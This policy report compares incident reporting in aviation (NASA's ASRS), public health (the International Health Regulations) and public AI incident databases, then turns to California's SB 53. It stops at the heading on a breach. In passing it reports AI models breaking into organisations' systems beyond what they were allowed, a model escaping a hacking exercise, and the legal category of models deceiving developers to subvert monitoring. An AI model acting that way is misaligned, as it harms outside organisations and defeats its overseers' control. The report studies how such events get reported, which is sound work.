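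If a captain today descends too early, as the United crew did, and realises it after landing, she can report it through a form on NASA's website, or through her airline's own form if the airline forwards its reports to NASA. NASA's staff first check whether she has described a crime or an accident. If so, they pass the report on with her name attached, to the Justice Department and the FAA for a crime, or to the NTSB and the FAA for an accident.

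Her report describes neither, so at least two analysts read it and look for the hazard. They may call her for details. They then delete everything that could identify her or anyone else and return the strip of the form with her name on it, time-stamped as proof that she filed. NASA keeps no copy of the strip. If the hazard looks urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else could fix it. The alert doesn't recommend a remedy, and NASA doesn't verify the report behind it. The analysts also choose some reports for a public database, which held about 7% of the total when Connell described it.

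The FAA may still learn of the early descent from a controller, and it can then find that the captain broke a rule. Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), however, it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- She broke the rule inadvertently.
- The case involves no crime, no accident and no sign that she is unfit to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
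- She can prove that she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she should have known about it.

"Inadvertently" is a stricter condition than it sounds. Shackelford's *Proving inadvertence to support an ASRP waiver of sanction*, a law firm article, describes a pilot who lost this protection even though the judge accepted that the conduct was not deliberate.

ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, according to NASA (2026), and has received over 2.3 million since it began. In February 2026 it received 8,846, more than half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots, and NASA issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 250 reports. In its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing about the cost of collecting the reports, NASA expected up to 126,000 a year, with airlines forwarding about 85% of them. Processing costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24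 a report.

The only detailed accounting of the alerts covers the first three months. NASA sent 130 and had answers to 108 by mid-August 1976. In 51 cases someone had acted or promised to, and in another 19 a fix was already under way when the alert arrived. Another 27 led to no action because the information was wrong or insufficient, or because there was no problem to fix. The rest were still under investigation or outside the FAA's powers. A false-alarm rate of one in four of the answered alerts seems tolerable when an alert is only a request to look into a possible problem.

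Accepting a wide range of reports also brings in hazards that nobody would have listed in advance. Pilots flying over the California desert reported blinding glare from the mirrors of a solar power plant that the FAA had approved. NASA issued an alert, the complaints reached the state's energy commission, and the plant's operators eventually repositioned the mirrors.

### What the system leaves out

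ASRS excludes accidents and crimes. Accident investigators have to establish what happened and who did what, which is hard with unverified reports that carry no names. Promising confidentiality to people who report their own crimes would also be hard to defend.

A drawback of this division is that each agency sees only part of the evidence and only the FAA can change the rules. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash* (2026) reported that helicopters and commercial planes had come closer than they should have near the airport more than 15,200 times since 2021, including 85 close calls. Several FAA and industry systems had recorded these events, but nobody had analysed them together in a way that led to changes in the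 airspace.

The NTSB's finding on the cause included the FAA's failure to review the available data and act on recommendations. The FAA had also responded too slowly to warnings before Flight 514. A confidential channel can bring in reports that a regulator would otherwise never receive, but it cannot make the regulator act on them.

### Eight other industries

Wei and Heim compared aviation's arrangements with those in nuclear power, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that regulators usually receive the reports that the law requires companies to make. It also makes sense for the public to send complaints to regulators, because regulators can order a company to fix the problem.

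A body without enforcement powers can more easily get voluntary reports from people who might be blamed. Wei and Heim add that regulators sometimes prefer not to collect reports that would make them look bad. This concern applies to the FAA because many of the hazards that pilots report involve its own air traffic control.

Most of the industries use both mandatory and voluntary reporting. Mandatory reporting generally covers severe harm, such as deaths and serious injuries, and it can change behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Voluntary reporting covers near misses and hazards, which are far more common and which many different people may notice.

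Extra reporting channels can fill gaps. At least ten systems besides the main one have supplied the FAA with reports of aircraft hitting wildlife, according to the longer version of Wei and Heim's study. But channels can also multiply with little planning. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates, which makes the data hard to combine.

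Aviation's model doesn't automatically work in other industries. NASA also runs a confidential near-miss system for railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. A likely reason is that the rail system requires an agreement with each company, while a pilot can report to ASRS without the airline's agreement.

Wei and Heim chose US industries that already had well-developed reporting, and they did not weigh costs against benefits. Their comparison is therefore better evidence of how reporting systems usually work than of whether a new industry should have one.

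### How far the model fits AI

Wei and Heim doubt that aviation's voluntary system would work for AI. Developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data, which others may need in order to learn from a failure. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions.

AI reports would also be harder to anonymize than aviation reports. In aviation, removing the names of airlines and aircraft could hide the source because many airlines flew similar planes on the same routes. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so a report that a model had escaped from a hacking exercise would point to a handful of them. Removing enough detail to hide the company might also remove what others could learn from the report. The problem is smaller for the many businesses that use AI models built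 by others.

Immunity may also be worth less to people who report AI near misses. The FAA can offer pilots a waiver because it can suspend their licences. AI engineers need no licence, and an engineer who reports a near miss probably has more to fear from an employer than from a regulator. Kris Shrishak's 2023 proposal, quoted in a compilation on AI incident reporting by Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues, would give people who report near misses limited immunity from fines. That would appeal mainly to companies, and only if the fines were a serious threat. Others have proposed adding near misses to the laws that already require AI companies to report incidents.

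Reporting a near miss also depends on somebody noticing it. The United crew knew what they had done once they reread the chart, whereas Anthropic's staff learned of their models' break-ins months later, by searching old test runs. A reporting system for AI modelled on ASRS would miss such cases unless developers also searched their own records.

Finally, aviation has an agreed unit of exposure, the flight. After the Flight 514 crash, the FAA required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. In *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*, the FAA credits this device and its successor with helping to cut crashes of that type from one in three million flights to fewer than one in 20 million.

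Nobody has agreed on an equivalent unit for AI, which could be a conversation, a task or an hour of running time. The rate of Anthropic's few break-ins differs by a factor of thousands depending on whether they are divided by the test runs it searched first or by the much larger set of transcripts it searched later. ASRS doesn't calculate rates, because its reports are voluntary and unverified, but it still finds hazards, and an AI version could do the same. Without rates, though, a regulator would struggle to tell whether a fix had made AI systems safer or people were using them less.

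## The International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations legally require 196 countries to report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, whereas reporting to NASA's aviation system is voluntary. The regulations originally covered a short list of diseases. In 2005 WHO's member states replaced the list with a duty to report any event that might become an international emergency, whatever its cause. Researchers have since measured how well officials handle the wider remit.

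### From four diseases to any event

The 1969 regulations covered cholera, plague, smallpox and yellow fever. A health ministry that learned of a first case had 24 hours to notify WHO by telegram or telex (*International Health Regulations*, United Nations Treaty Series, 1971). WHO could investigate an outbreak on site only with the government's consent.

An earlier list, from 1951, also included typhus and relapsing fever. WHO's members dropped smallpox after its eradication, which left three diseases. By then doctors had identified Ebola and AIDS, but the regulations did not require governments to report either.

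WHO's members called for a revision of the regulations in 1995, but the work moved slowly until the SARS outbreak. SARS, a new and often fatal pneumonia, appeared in southern China in November 2002. The regulations did not require the Chinese government to report it, because a disease that was still unknown could not be on their list. China first reported the outbreak to WHO in February 2003, and SARS killed nearly 800 people in several countries. The gap in the rules was only part of the problem, because Chinese officials were still concealing cases in Beijing in April 2003, after WHO had begun asking about them.

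The revised regulations took effect in June 2007. They require each government to tell WHO about any event that might be a "public health emergency of international concern". Baker and Fidler (2006) point out in *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* that the new definition of disease includes any illness that threatens people, regardless of its source. A chemical leak, contaminated food or a release of radioactive material can therefore qualify. WHO also gained the right to act on unofficial reports, such as news stories, and to ask the government concerned to confirm them.

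### A Lassa fever case in Germany

Countries needed a procedure for choosing what to report once their duty widened from three diseases to any emergency, as Rodier, Greenspan and colleagues (2007) explain in *Global Public Health Security*. The procedure is a flow chart in Annex 2 of the regulations. Each country has a National Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour, which normally coordinates the assessment and sends the report.

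In March 2016 a German laboratory confirmed Lassa fever, a viral disease that can cause severe bleeding, in a patient who had worked at a hospital in Togo. Officials using Annex 2 would take such a case through four steps:

1. They check whether it is smallpox, polio from a wild virus, SARS or human influenza of a new subtype. Even a single case of these must go to WHO in all circumstances. Lassa fever is not one of them.
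2. They check a second list, which includes cholera, yellow fever and viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola and Lassa. Officials don't have to report these automatically, but must always put them through the questions in the next step. They do the same with any other event that might matter internationally, including one with an unknown cause.
3. They answer four questions. Does the event do serious harm to public health? Is it unusual or unexpected? Is there a real danger that it will spread to other countries? Is there a real danger that governments will restrict travel or trade because of it?
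4. If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Otherwise officials keep watching and reassess when they learn more.

Lassa fever does not normally occur in Germany, so the case was unusual, and the patient had already carried the virus from one continent to another. The answers to two of the questions are therefore yes, even if officials disagree about whether one patient amounts to a serious public health impact.

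The laboratory confirmed the disease on the night of 9 March, and Germany's focal point formally reported it to WHO the next day, along with the focal points of Togo and the United States. According to *Control measures following a case of imported Lassa fever from Togo*, a surgeon who had treated the same patient in Togo reached the United States with a fever on 12 March and tested positive on the 13th.

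### Reporting an event without declaring an emergency

The short list removes officials' discretion where delay would do the most harm. Gomez and colleagues borrow this idea for a set of AI escalation rules. The four questions are about an event's consequences, so officials can apply them to a virus or a chemical without separate rules. National officials do the first sorting, so WHO does not have to read about every local outbreak of food poisoning.

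The list seems easier to adopt than the questions. *Capacity of Public Health Surveillance to Comply with Revised International Health Regulations* describes a 2009 survey of US states and similar jurisdictions. More than 90% required doctors or laboratories to report suspected cases of the four listed diseases within 24 hours, but only 25% used WHO's questions when assessing risks.

A country that notifies WHO is only reporting that an event might be an emergency. WHO can post the information on a site for governments, and it applies further criteria before issuing a public notice. *Disseminating information on acute public health events globally* lists public interest and whether the country needs international help among these criteria. WHO issued a public notice about the Lassa case two weeks after Germany reported it, but did not declare an emergency.

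Only WHO's Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern, normally with advice from an Emergency Committee of outside experts. The event must be extraordinary, pose a risk to other countries through the spread of disease and potentially require a coordinated international response. WHO made eight such declarations between 2007 and the end of 2024. Because reporting an event is separate from declaring an emergency, officials can report events on weak evidence while WHO keeps a high threshold for declarations.

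### How consistently officials answer the questions

Annex 2's wide wording covers nearly all the important events and many unimportant ones. In *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2012), Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues had an investigator apply Annex 2 to 175 past disease events, using only what people knew at the time. Three experts then judged, with hindsight, which events had been of international concern. The investigator would have reported 44 of the 46 that were, but also 80 of the 129 that were not.

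Nearly two in three reports would have been false alarms. Edelstein and colleagues considered this acceptable because missing a real emergency is far worse than a false alarm and countries were sending few notifications. They warned that it could become a problem if countries sent more. In practice, focal points would have screened out some of the trivial events before applying Annex 2.

The investigator and the experts agreed least on the questions about seriousness and unusualness. Their answers matched on about half the events for seriousness and 58% for unusualness, compared with 81% for international spread and 96% for travel and trade restrictions. Stricter definitions would presumably cut false alarms, but the loose wording also lets officials apply the questions to threats nobody has foreseen.

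Countries also judge the same event differently. For *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues sent ten invented events to focal points, and 142 countries replied. On a typical event, 78% of them gave the same answer. Agreement was high on six events, but on the other four the typical figure was 55%, close to an even split. Focal points agreed that heavy arsenic contamination of drinking water was serious, but were divided over whether a moderate rise in dengue cases was.

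Nearly two-thirds of the countries broke the two-answer rule at least once, usually by answering yes twice and then deciding not to report. Officials apparently used the questions as a guide to their own judgment. If the countries had followed the rule strictly, they would have raised more false alarms without catching significantly more of the events that the study's expert panel considered reportable.

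Slow trends were hard to assess here too. One invented event was the local appearance of a bacterium resistant to every available antibiotic. Most focal points thought it serious, but they disagreed about whether it was unexpected, because resistance has been growing for years. Even so, Edelstein and colleagues found no strong evidence that Annex 2 worked worse for drug resistance than for other events. Their cases were new kinds of resistance, whose first appearance someone can report. A harm that only persists or grows may need a different method. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking AI harms through phases like those of an epidemic.

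The wider legal remit did not automatically give national focal points access to wider information. Anema, Druyts and colleagues surveyed 133 focal points in 2009 and 2010 for *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (2012). About 95% had access to data on new kinds of influenza, but only 39% had access to data on chemical contamination and 29% to data on radioactive spills. 6% received surveillance data from their country's energy agencies. Most focal points are in health ministries, so a government could be legally bound to report a chemical accident that its reporting office did not know about.

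### Why notifications run late

The 24-hour deadline starts only once a country has finished its assessment, so a government can put off the assessment without missing the deadline. In 2023 five countries, including India, Russia and the United States, proposed giving governments 48 hours to complete the assessment, according to a compilation of amendments by WHO (2023). WHO's members left this limit out of the amendments they adopted the following year.

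In the survey by Anema and colleagues, 89% of focal points called the 24-hour deadline reasonable, but 40% needed clearance from two or three people or offices before they could notify WHO. A decade later, in late 2019, Packer, Halabi and colleagues heard from 121 focal points, and more than a third still needed officials in other ministries or agencies to clear their notifications (*A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, 2021).

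Many also described political and economic pressures. Of the officials who responded to Packer and colleagues, 41% said a lack of authority affected how promptly they reported, 40% mentioned damage to their country's image and 33% mentioned tourism or trade. More than half worried about what WHO would do with the information. Only 5% said they had ever decided against notifying a potential emergency, and one gave the reason as "maybe fear of its impact". The officials were describing their own offices, so they may have understated the pressure.

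Pilots who report their mistakes to NASA get some protection from punishment, but a country that reports an outbreak has much less. The regulations are meant to prevent unnecessary restrictions on travel and trade, but WHO can't compel other governments to keep their borders open. Separating notification from an emergency declaration only partly reduces the risk of such restrictions, since another government can react as soon as it learns of the event.

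### Ebola and COVID-19

The largest Ebola epidemic on record began in Guinea, where the first known patient fell ill in December 2013. Health workers took about three months to identify the virus, and WHO learned of it in March 2014. The Director-General declared an emergency on 8 August, after Ebola had reached three more countries and killed more than 900 people. The remit covered Ebola, which was on the second list in Annex 2. The response was late because local detection was slow and WHO took more than four months to declare an emergency after learning of the outbreak. A committee that reviewed the response also found that many focal points lacked the authority, training and resources to do their work, as Packer and colleagues recount.

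COVID-19 was a harder test because it was a new disease, as SARS had been. This time the regulations covered it from the start, since officials could answer yes to the questions about seriousness and unusualness before anyone had identified the virus. WHO's office in China learned of the cases on 31 December 2019 from a public statement by Wuhan's health authority. WHO asked the Chinese government for details the next day and received them on 3 January. WHO's right to follow up unofficial information was useful, but it still depended on China for the facts.

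The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and could not agree on whether the outbreak was an emergency. The Director-General declared one on 30 January, when WHO knew of fewer than 100 cases outside China. An earlier declaration might have helped, but even after the declaration, many governments took few precautions until March.

WHO moved much faster in 2026. In May the Director-General declared an emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda before convening the Emergency Committee. At that point the Congolese province at the centre of the outbreak had eight laboratory-confirmed cases and 246 suspected ones, according to dpa-AFX's *Ebola Outbreak In Central Africa Declared International Emergency*. WHO warned that the true number was probably higher.

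The epidemic still grew, and by August it was the second largest Ebola outbreak ever recorded. "It had a big head start, and we are still playing catch-up," said the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, in Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak remains global health emergency as cases surge* (2026). By 17 November WHO (2026) had counted more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths. The Congolese health minister suggested that infected people stay in their communities for longer because this strain's early symptoms are less distinctive. A fast declaration could not make up for the time the virus had spread undetected, and no vaccine against the strain had been approved.

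The 1969 list contributed to the late warning about SARS, and the 2005 revision fixed that weakness. The later failures came mainly from poor detection, pressure on the countries reporting, and slow decisions by WHO and governments. A problem of scope may remain for chemical and radioactive accidents, because focal points must report them but often lack the information to do so.

### The 2024 amendments

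WHO's members amended the regulations again on 1 June 2024, adding a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", for the most serious outbreaks of infectious disease. The changes took effect on 19 September 2025. In May 2026, WHO judged that the Ebola outbreak did not meet the criteria for this level. The new level again separates the decision to report from the decision about how strong a warning to issue.

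The amendments do not bind every country. According to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article from the partisan Canadian outlet Rebel News, the United States rejected them and says it left WHO in January 2026, while Canada accepted them later than most countries, with effect from May 2026.

Each country that accepts the amendments must also name a National IHR Authority to coordinate how it carries out the regulations. The University of Ottawa's *Global health law evolves* puts this change first among the amendments. The new authority could help with the delays that focal points describe if it has enough power to settle disputes between ministries. It could also become one more office whose approval a focal point needs before notifying WHO.

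## Public databases of AI incidents

Public databases of AI incidents rely almost entirely on the news. WHO may also follow up news stories, but it relies mainly on governments to report outbreaks. Companies have no duty to report to the databases, and the databases' editors can't demand documents or inspect a system. But the databases can cover any AI system in any country, and their remits are the widest now in use for AI.

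### Three databases

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in 2020. It records incidents in which an AI system played a part in alleged harm or "near harm" to people, property or the environment. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors apparently send in stories they happen to read.

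The editors look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal link between the two, harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). To check the causal link, they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Forecasts, routine outages and model errors confined to testing normally fail these criteria. The Claude break-ins would pass, because the models reached real organisations, but the editors could not have listed them before Anthropic disclosed them.

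Near misses count only if something outside the system prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts its power, that is near harm, but it usually isn't if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. This rule excludes many routine safety stops, but it also excludes cases in which the last safeguard barely worked, which NASA's aviation reporting system would accept.

The editors keep a separate category, "issues", for risks that have not yet produced an event. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, explain that a backlog of such submissions had built up because they did not fit the definition of an incident. The database is growing faster. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reported 148 new incidents from May to July 2026, which took the numbering to 1,618, compared with 108 in the roundup for November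 to January.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is roughly ten times as large. It held about 14,650 entries in early May 2026, according to the OECD, and about 19,530 in early December, so it grew by about 23 entries a day.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor uses software to select events. A commercial news platform processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. One OpenAI language model discards groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and if most of them get a different label from the event's, the event takes that label instead.

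The OECD's hazard category includes any event involving AI that could plausibly lead to an incident. This covers near misses, but it can also cover events in which nothing went wrong. When Mengesha and colleagues counted the OECD's entries in 2026, more than a third were hazards.

The AIAAIC Repository, short for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies, also takes submissions from the public. Under the definition that Sidhu and colleagues quote, an incident is a sudden loss, disruption or crisis that comes to public notice and causes or could cause harm. Read literally, "sudden" would exclude a hiring tool that disadvantages the same applicants for years, although the word "controversies" in the name suggests that the repository is less strict in practice.

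### What a wide remit takes in

In June 2026 the OECD monitor added the entry *U.S. Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Model Disrupt South Korea's Cybersecurity Collaboration*. The US government had restricted foreign access to Anthropic's advanced models, including access for South Korean agencies and companies in a cybersecurity project called Glasswing. The monitor's software classed this as a hazard. The published explanation was that the restriction could disrupt AI development, collaboration and "national AI sovereignty", though it had not yet caused direct harm. The OECD attaches a notice that entries do not represent its official views.

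The entry doesn't meet the OECD's own definition of a hazard, which has to come from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system. Here a government was stopping people from using one. Loss of sovereignty is not among the listed harms either. The best argument for keeping the entry is that Korean defenders without the model might fail to stop an attack on critical infrastructure, which is a listed harm, but that reasoning would make almost any refusal to supply an AI system a hazard. The news still mattered to governments, and an office told to report major developments in AI should have passed it on.

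Other entries are further from any danger. In November the monitor listed a hazard in which SpaceX's creditors objected to sending AI chips into orbit because they could not repossess them there. It also listed South Korea's rejection of Tesla's application to offer its self-driving software, even though the regulator was doing its job. The OECD list for the same day included a ransomware attack in which, according to a former US government hacker, more than 30 AI agents broke into a company, stole its data and deployed the ransomware within 14 minutes.

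The labels aren't reliable enough for a user to hide the hazards and look only at incidents. One entry labelled an incident, dated 1 December, combines a breach of Canadian government networks with a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network. A second entry for that day appears to describe the same Canadian breach alone.

### What the counts can show

A rising count of incidents can mean that AI systems do more harm per use, that more people use them, or that journalists and victims report more of what goes wrong. Readers cannot tell from the databases which of these explanations apply.

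Press coverage also favours some harms over others. According to Mengesha and colleagues, a harm reaches a database only if somebody detects it, recognises that AI was involved, records it and tells someone whose report the database will pick up. A database will probably include an American chatbot's shocking reply that spreads on social media, but probably not a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country, since no victim has the money to sue and no journalist covers the story.

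Repeated reports inflate the incident counts. The OECD's software adds articles to an entry for only four days, so news of a lawsuit months later is likely to become a new entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for US cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches for 2025, but only three cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles. Entry dates can also mislead. One entry dated 20 November concerns an OpenAI agent that got into Australian Medicare data in June.

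Self-driving cars offer the clearest check on press-based counts, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the AI Incident Database for 2019 to early 2025. The state recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the database never recorded more than four. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match, and allowing for delays in press coverage barely raised it.

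The databases can still show that a kind of harm has happened, and Mengesha and colleagues think the totals are a reasonable minimum for most harms despite the double counting. The databases can also show what the press is covering. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and tracks which are gaining or losing coverage. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that share depends on how much else journalists write about AI.

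### Comparing harm with use

Mengesha and colleagues try to get a usable trend by estimating harm and use separately. The analyst first writes a precise question, such as how many conversations a year between US users and chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm include a reply that encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. The analyst then estimates the harm and the number of relevant conversations for two periods, from official data if possible and otherwise from partial sources or expert judgment. If the evidence cannot settle even the order of magnitude, the analyst declines to answer. Otherwise the two trends together give one of four results:

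- Escalating: harm per use is rising, and use is steady or growing.
- Mitigating: use is growing, and harm per use is steady or falling.
- Concentrating: use is falling, and harm per use is steady or rising.
- Receding: harm per use is falling, and use is steady or falling.

A simulation varies the estimates within their margins of error and gives a probability for each result.

Most of the evidence on the chatbot question came from OpenAI, which had said that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published how often its models responded badly in difficult cases. Mengesha and colleagues extended these rates to all chatbots. They estimated that relevant conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025 and bad responses from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the share of bad responses fell from about 60% to 33%.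 The simulation gave a 59% chance of "mitigating" and a 10% chance of "escalating", and the rest was too uncertain to classify.

The totals are probably too high, because OpenAI measured the rate of bad responses on "challenging" conversations and the researchers applied it to all conversations. The trend is more believable, provided the error was about the same in both years. It also depends on other companies' chatbots having improved as ChatGPT did, which is doubtful for the companion chatbots popular with teenagers. The label "mitigating" sounds reassuring despite an extra 1.6 million bad responses, and Mengesha and colleagues warn that it has to be read beside the totals.

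The incident databases contributed almost nothing to this result, because a handful of known cases sets only a very low minimum for a harm in the millions. The method works best where reporting is compulsory. Companies reported 537 crashes of automated vehicles to the US road safety regulator for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, but estimated mileage more than tripled, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The simulation gave a 91% chance that the harm was "mitigating".

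It does worst on deliberate attacks. The researchers could not classify deepfake scams or AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms. Attackers don't declare their attempts, and failed attacks mostly go unreported. In one industry dataset, confirmed breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The researchers attributed the fall to changes in who supplied the data, and no source showed which breaches involved AI.

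### Phases borrowed from epidemics

Abraham and colleagues assign a phase to each type of incident, much as health agencies did with COVID-19 when case counts were unreliable. The six phases are no evidence of occurrence, rare, rapidly expanding, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated. Each has a suggested response, ranging from watching for early signs to audits and enforcement. Their software corrects the incident counts for reporting delays, usage and media attention where it has the data, then applies rules to assign a phase based on the level and trend of the resulting figures.

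They tested this on 75 self-driving incidents and ran the same rules on California's collision reports. The two sets of phases agreed in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. They concluded that software can't determine the phase from press reports and that expert panels should do it, using the data as an aid.

Their evidence for panels is thin. The researchers did the reasoning themselves by reading the reports behind the counts, and picked out Waymo's first incident in 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's exit in 2023 as turning points. They knew how events had turned out, which a panel making a declaration at the time would not. They also say that these were changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was.

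The deepfake results look more like a warning. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 incidents from 2017 to 2025 and used the popularity of eight open-source tools on the code-sharing site GitHub as a stand-in for use. The risk adjusted for use jumped in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. But the software found that date using data up to September 2025, so the result doesn't show that an analyst would have seen the change in 2022. The six-phase rules also gave the final label as "endemic and mitigated", but the researchers judged the risk "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any measure reduced it at a structural level.

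The two methods can also suggest different trends. For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues' rules gave "rapid expansion" in February 2025, based on the number of incidents, while Mengesha and colleagues' comparison of 2024 with 2025 gave "mitigating", based on incidents per mile. An official who saw only the labels might tighten regulation in response to the first and relax it in response to the second.

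### Archives or warning systems

Atherton and McGregor call the AI Incident Database a "curated archive", while the OECD set up its monitor to supply real-time evidence and foresight. Where danger is imminent, all the databases can fairly be called archives, because they depend on somebody else noticing an event and publishing it. The average delay before a report was 170 days for self-driving incidents. The typical delay for deepfakes since 2021 has been one day, but the harm has usually happened by then. The new methods do not find new dangers either. Mengesha and colleagues write that theirs "will not identify emergent harm mechanisms", because the analyst has to name the harm before measuring it.

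The criticism that these databases warn too late is less convincing for harms that build up over years, because a late warning can still be useful. The databases include small cases that fall far below the thresholds in laws such as California's, so analysts can look for patterns among them. Analysts can also use past cases to choose indicators for a watch list. Mengesha and colleagues surveyed 44 professionals, and 42 said they would use published trends if they could trust the method.

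Someone must also be able to act on the trend. Uber suspended its self-driving programme after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Abraham and colleagues point out that no company has that kind of control over deepfake tools, which programmers had copied thousands of times before any regulator took an interest.

The databases' work mostly ends with publication, and they have no escalation rule like WHO's, but readers still treat them as a source of warnings. In February 2026 Atherton wrote in a blog post for the AI Incident Database that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". The post was published without a panel or any agreed threshold for raising an alarm. Four days later The Guardian reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. Abraham and colleagues, who include one of the database's founders, see this as a sign that the public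 wants such declarations and as a reason to make them more carefully.

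## California's SB 53 and the Hugging Face breach

Editors of public databases learn of an AI incident only if somebody publicises it. California's legislators wanted the state to learn of incidents involving the most powerful models without relying on publicity, so they required developers to report certain incidents to it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in September 2025. Ten months later, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and state officials decided that the law did not require OpenAI to report the breach.

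### The four kinds of reportable incident

The duty to report falls on frontier developers, which the law identifies by computing power. A company is one if it has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or has started to. These developers must report every "critical safety incident", a term that covers four things in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025):

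- Theft or tampering: someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, or alters or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- Catastrophe: harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- Loss of control: people lose control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception: a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

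Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

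People often confuse these definitions. In CalMatters' transcript of a 10 August hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, applies the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion to loss of control, although a single injury is enough if a loss of control causes it. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) mentions deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks but omits deception, the only category that can apply before anyone is harmed.

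The law adds to the confusion by including a second, wider definition in its section on whistleblowers. Under that definition, the theft of a model's weights counts even if it leads only to property damage. The definition helps decide which employees the law protects but does not affect what companies must report.

### Deadlines and recipients

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The most urgent notices may therefore go first to a body other than the Office.

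The state's form is required to ask for only four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports, but the office is required to review only developers' reports.

Three state bodies share the work under the law:

- The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send it summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.
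- The Attorney General receives reports from whistleblowers and can sue large developers for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the law sets no penalty for them if they don't.
- The Department of Technology recommends each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer.

None of these bodies is responsible for updating the list of reportable incidents. At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow, the emergency office's deputy director for homeland security, said SB 53 was designed to evolve with technology. That description fits the rules on who must report better than the rules on what they must report, which only the legislature can change.

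The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The emergency office can pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, after considering risks to trade secrets and security. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual summary that does not identify companies.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same four categories as SB 53 but give developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. New York's original bill was wider and would have required companies to report hacking incidents even if they only had the potential to cause serious harm, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*.

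### The breach

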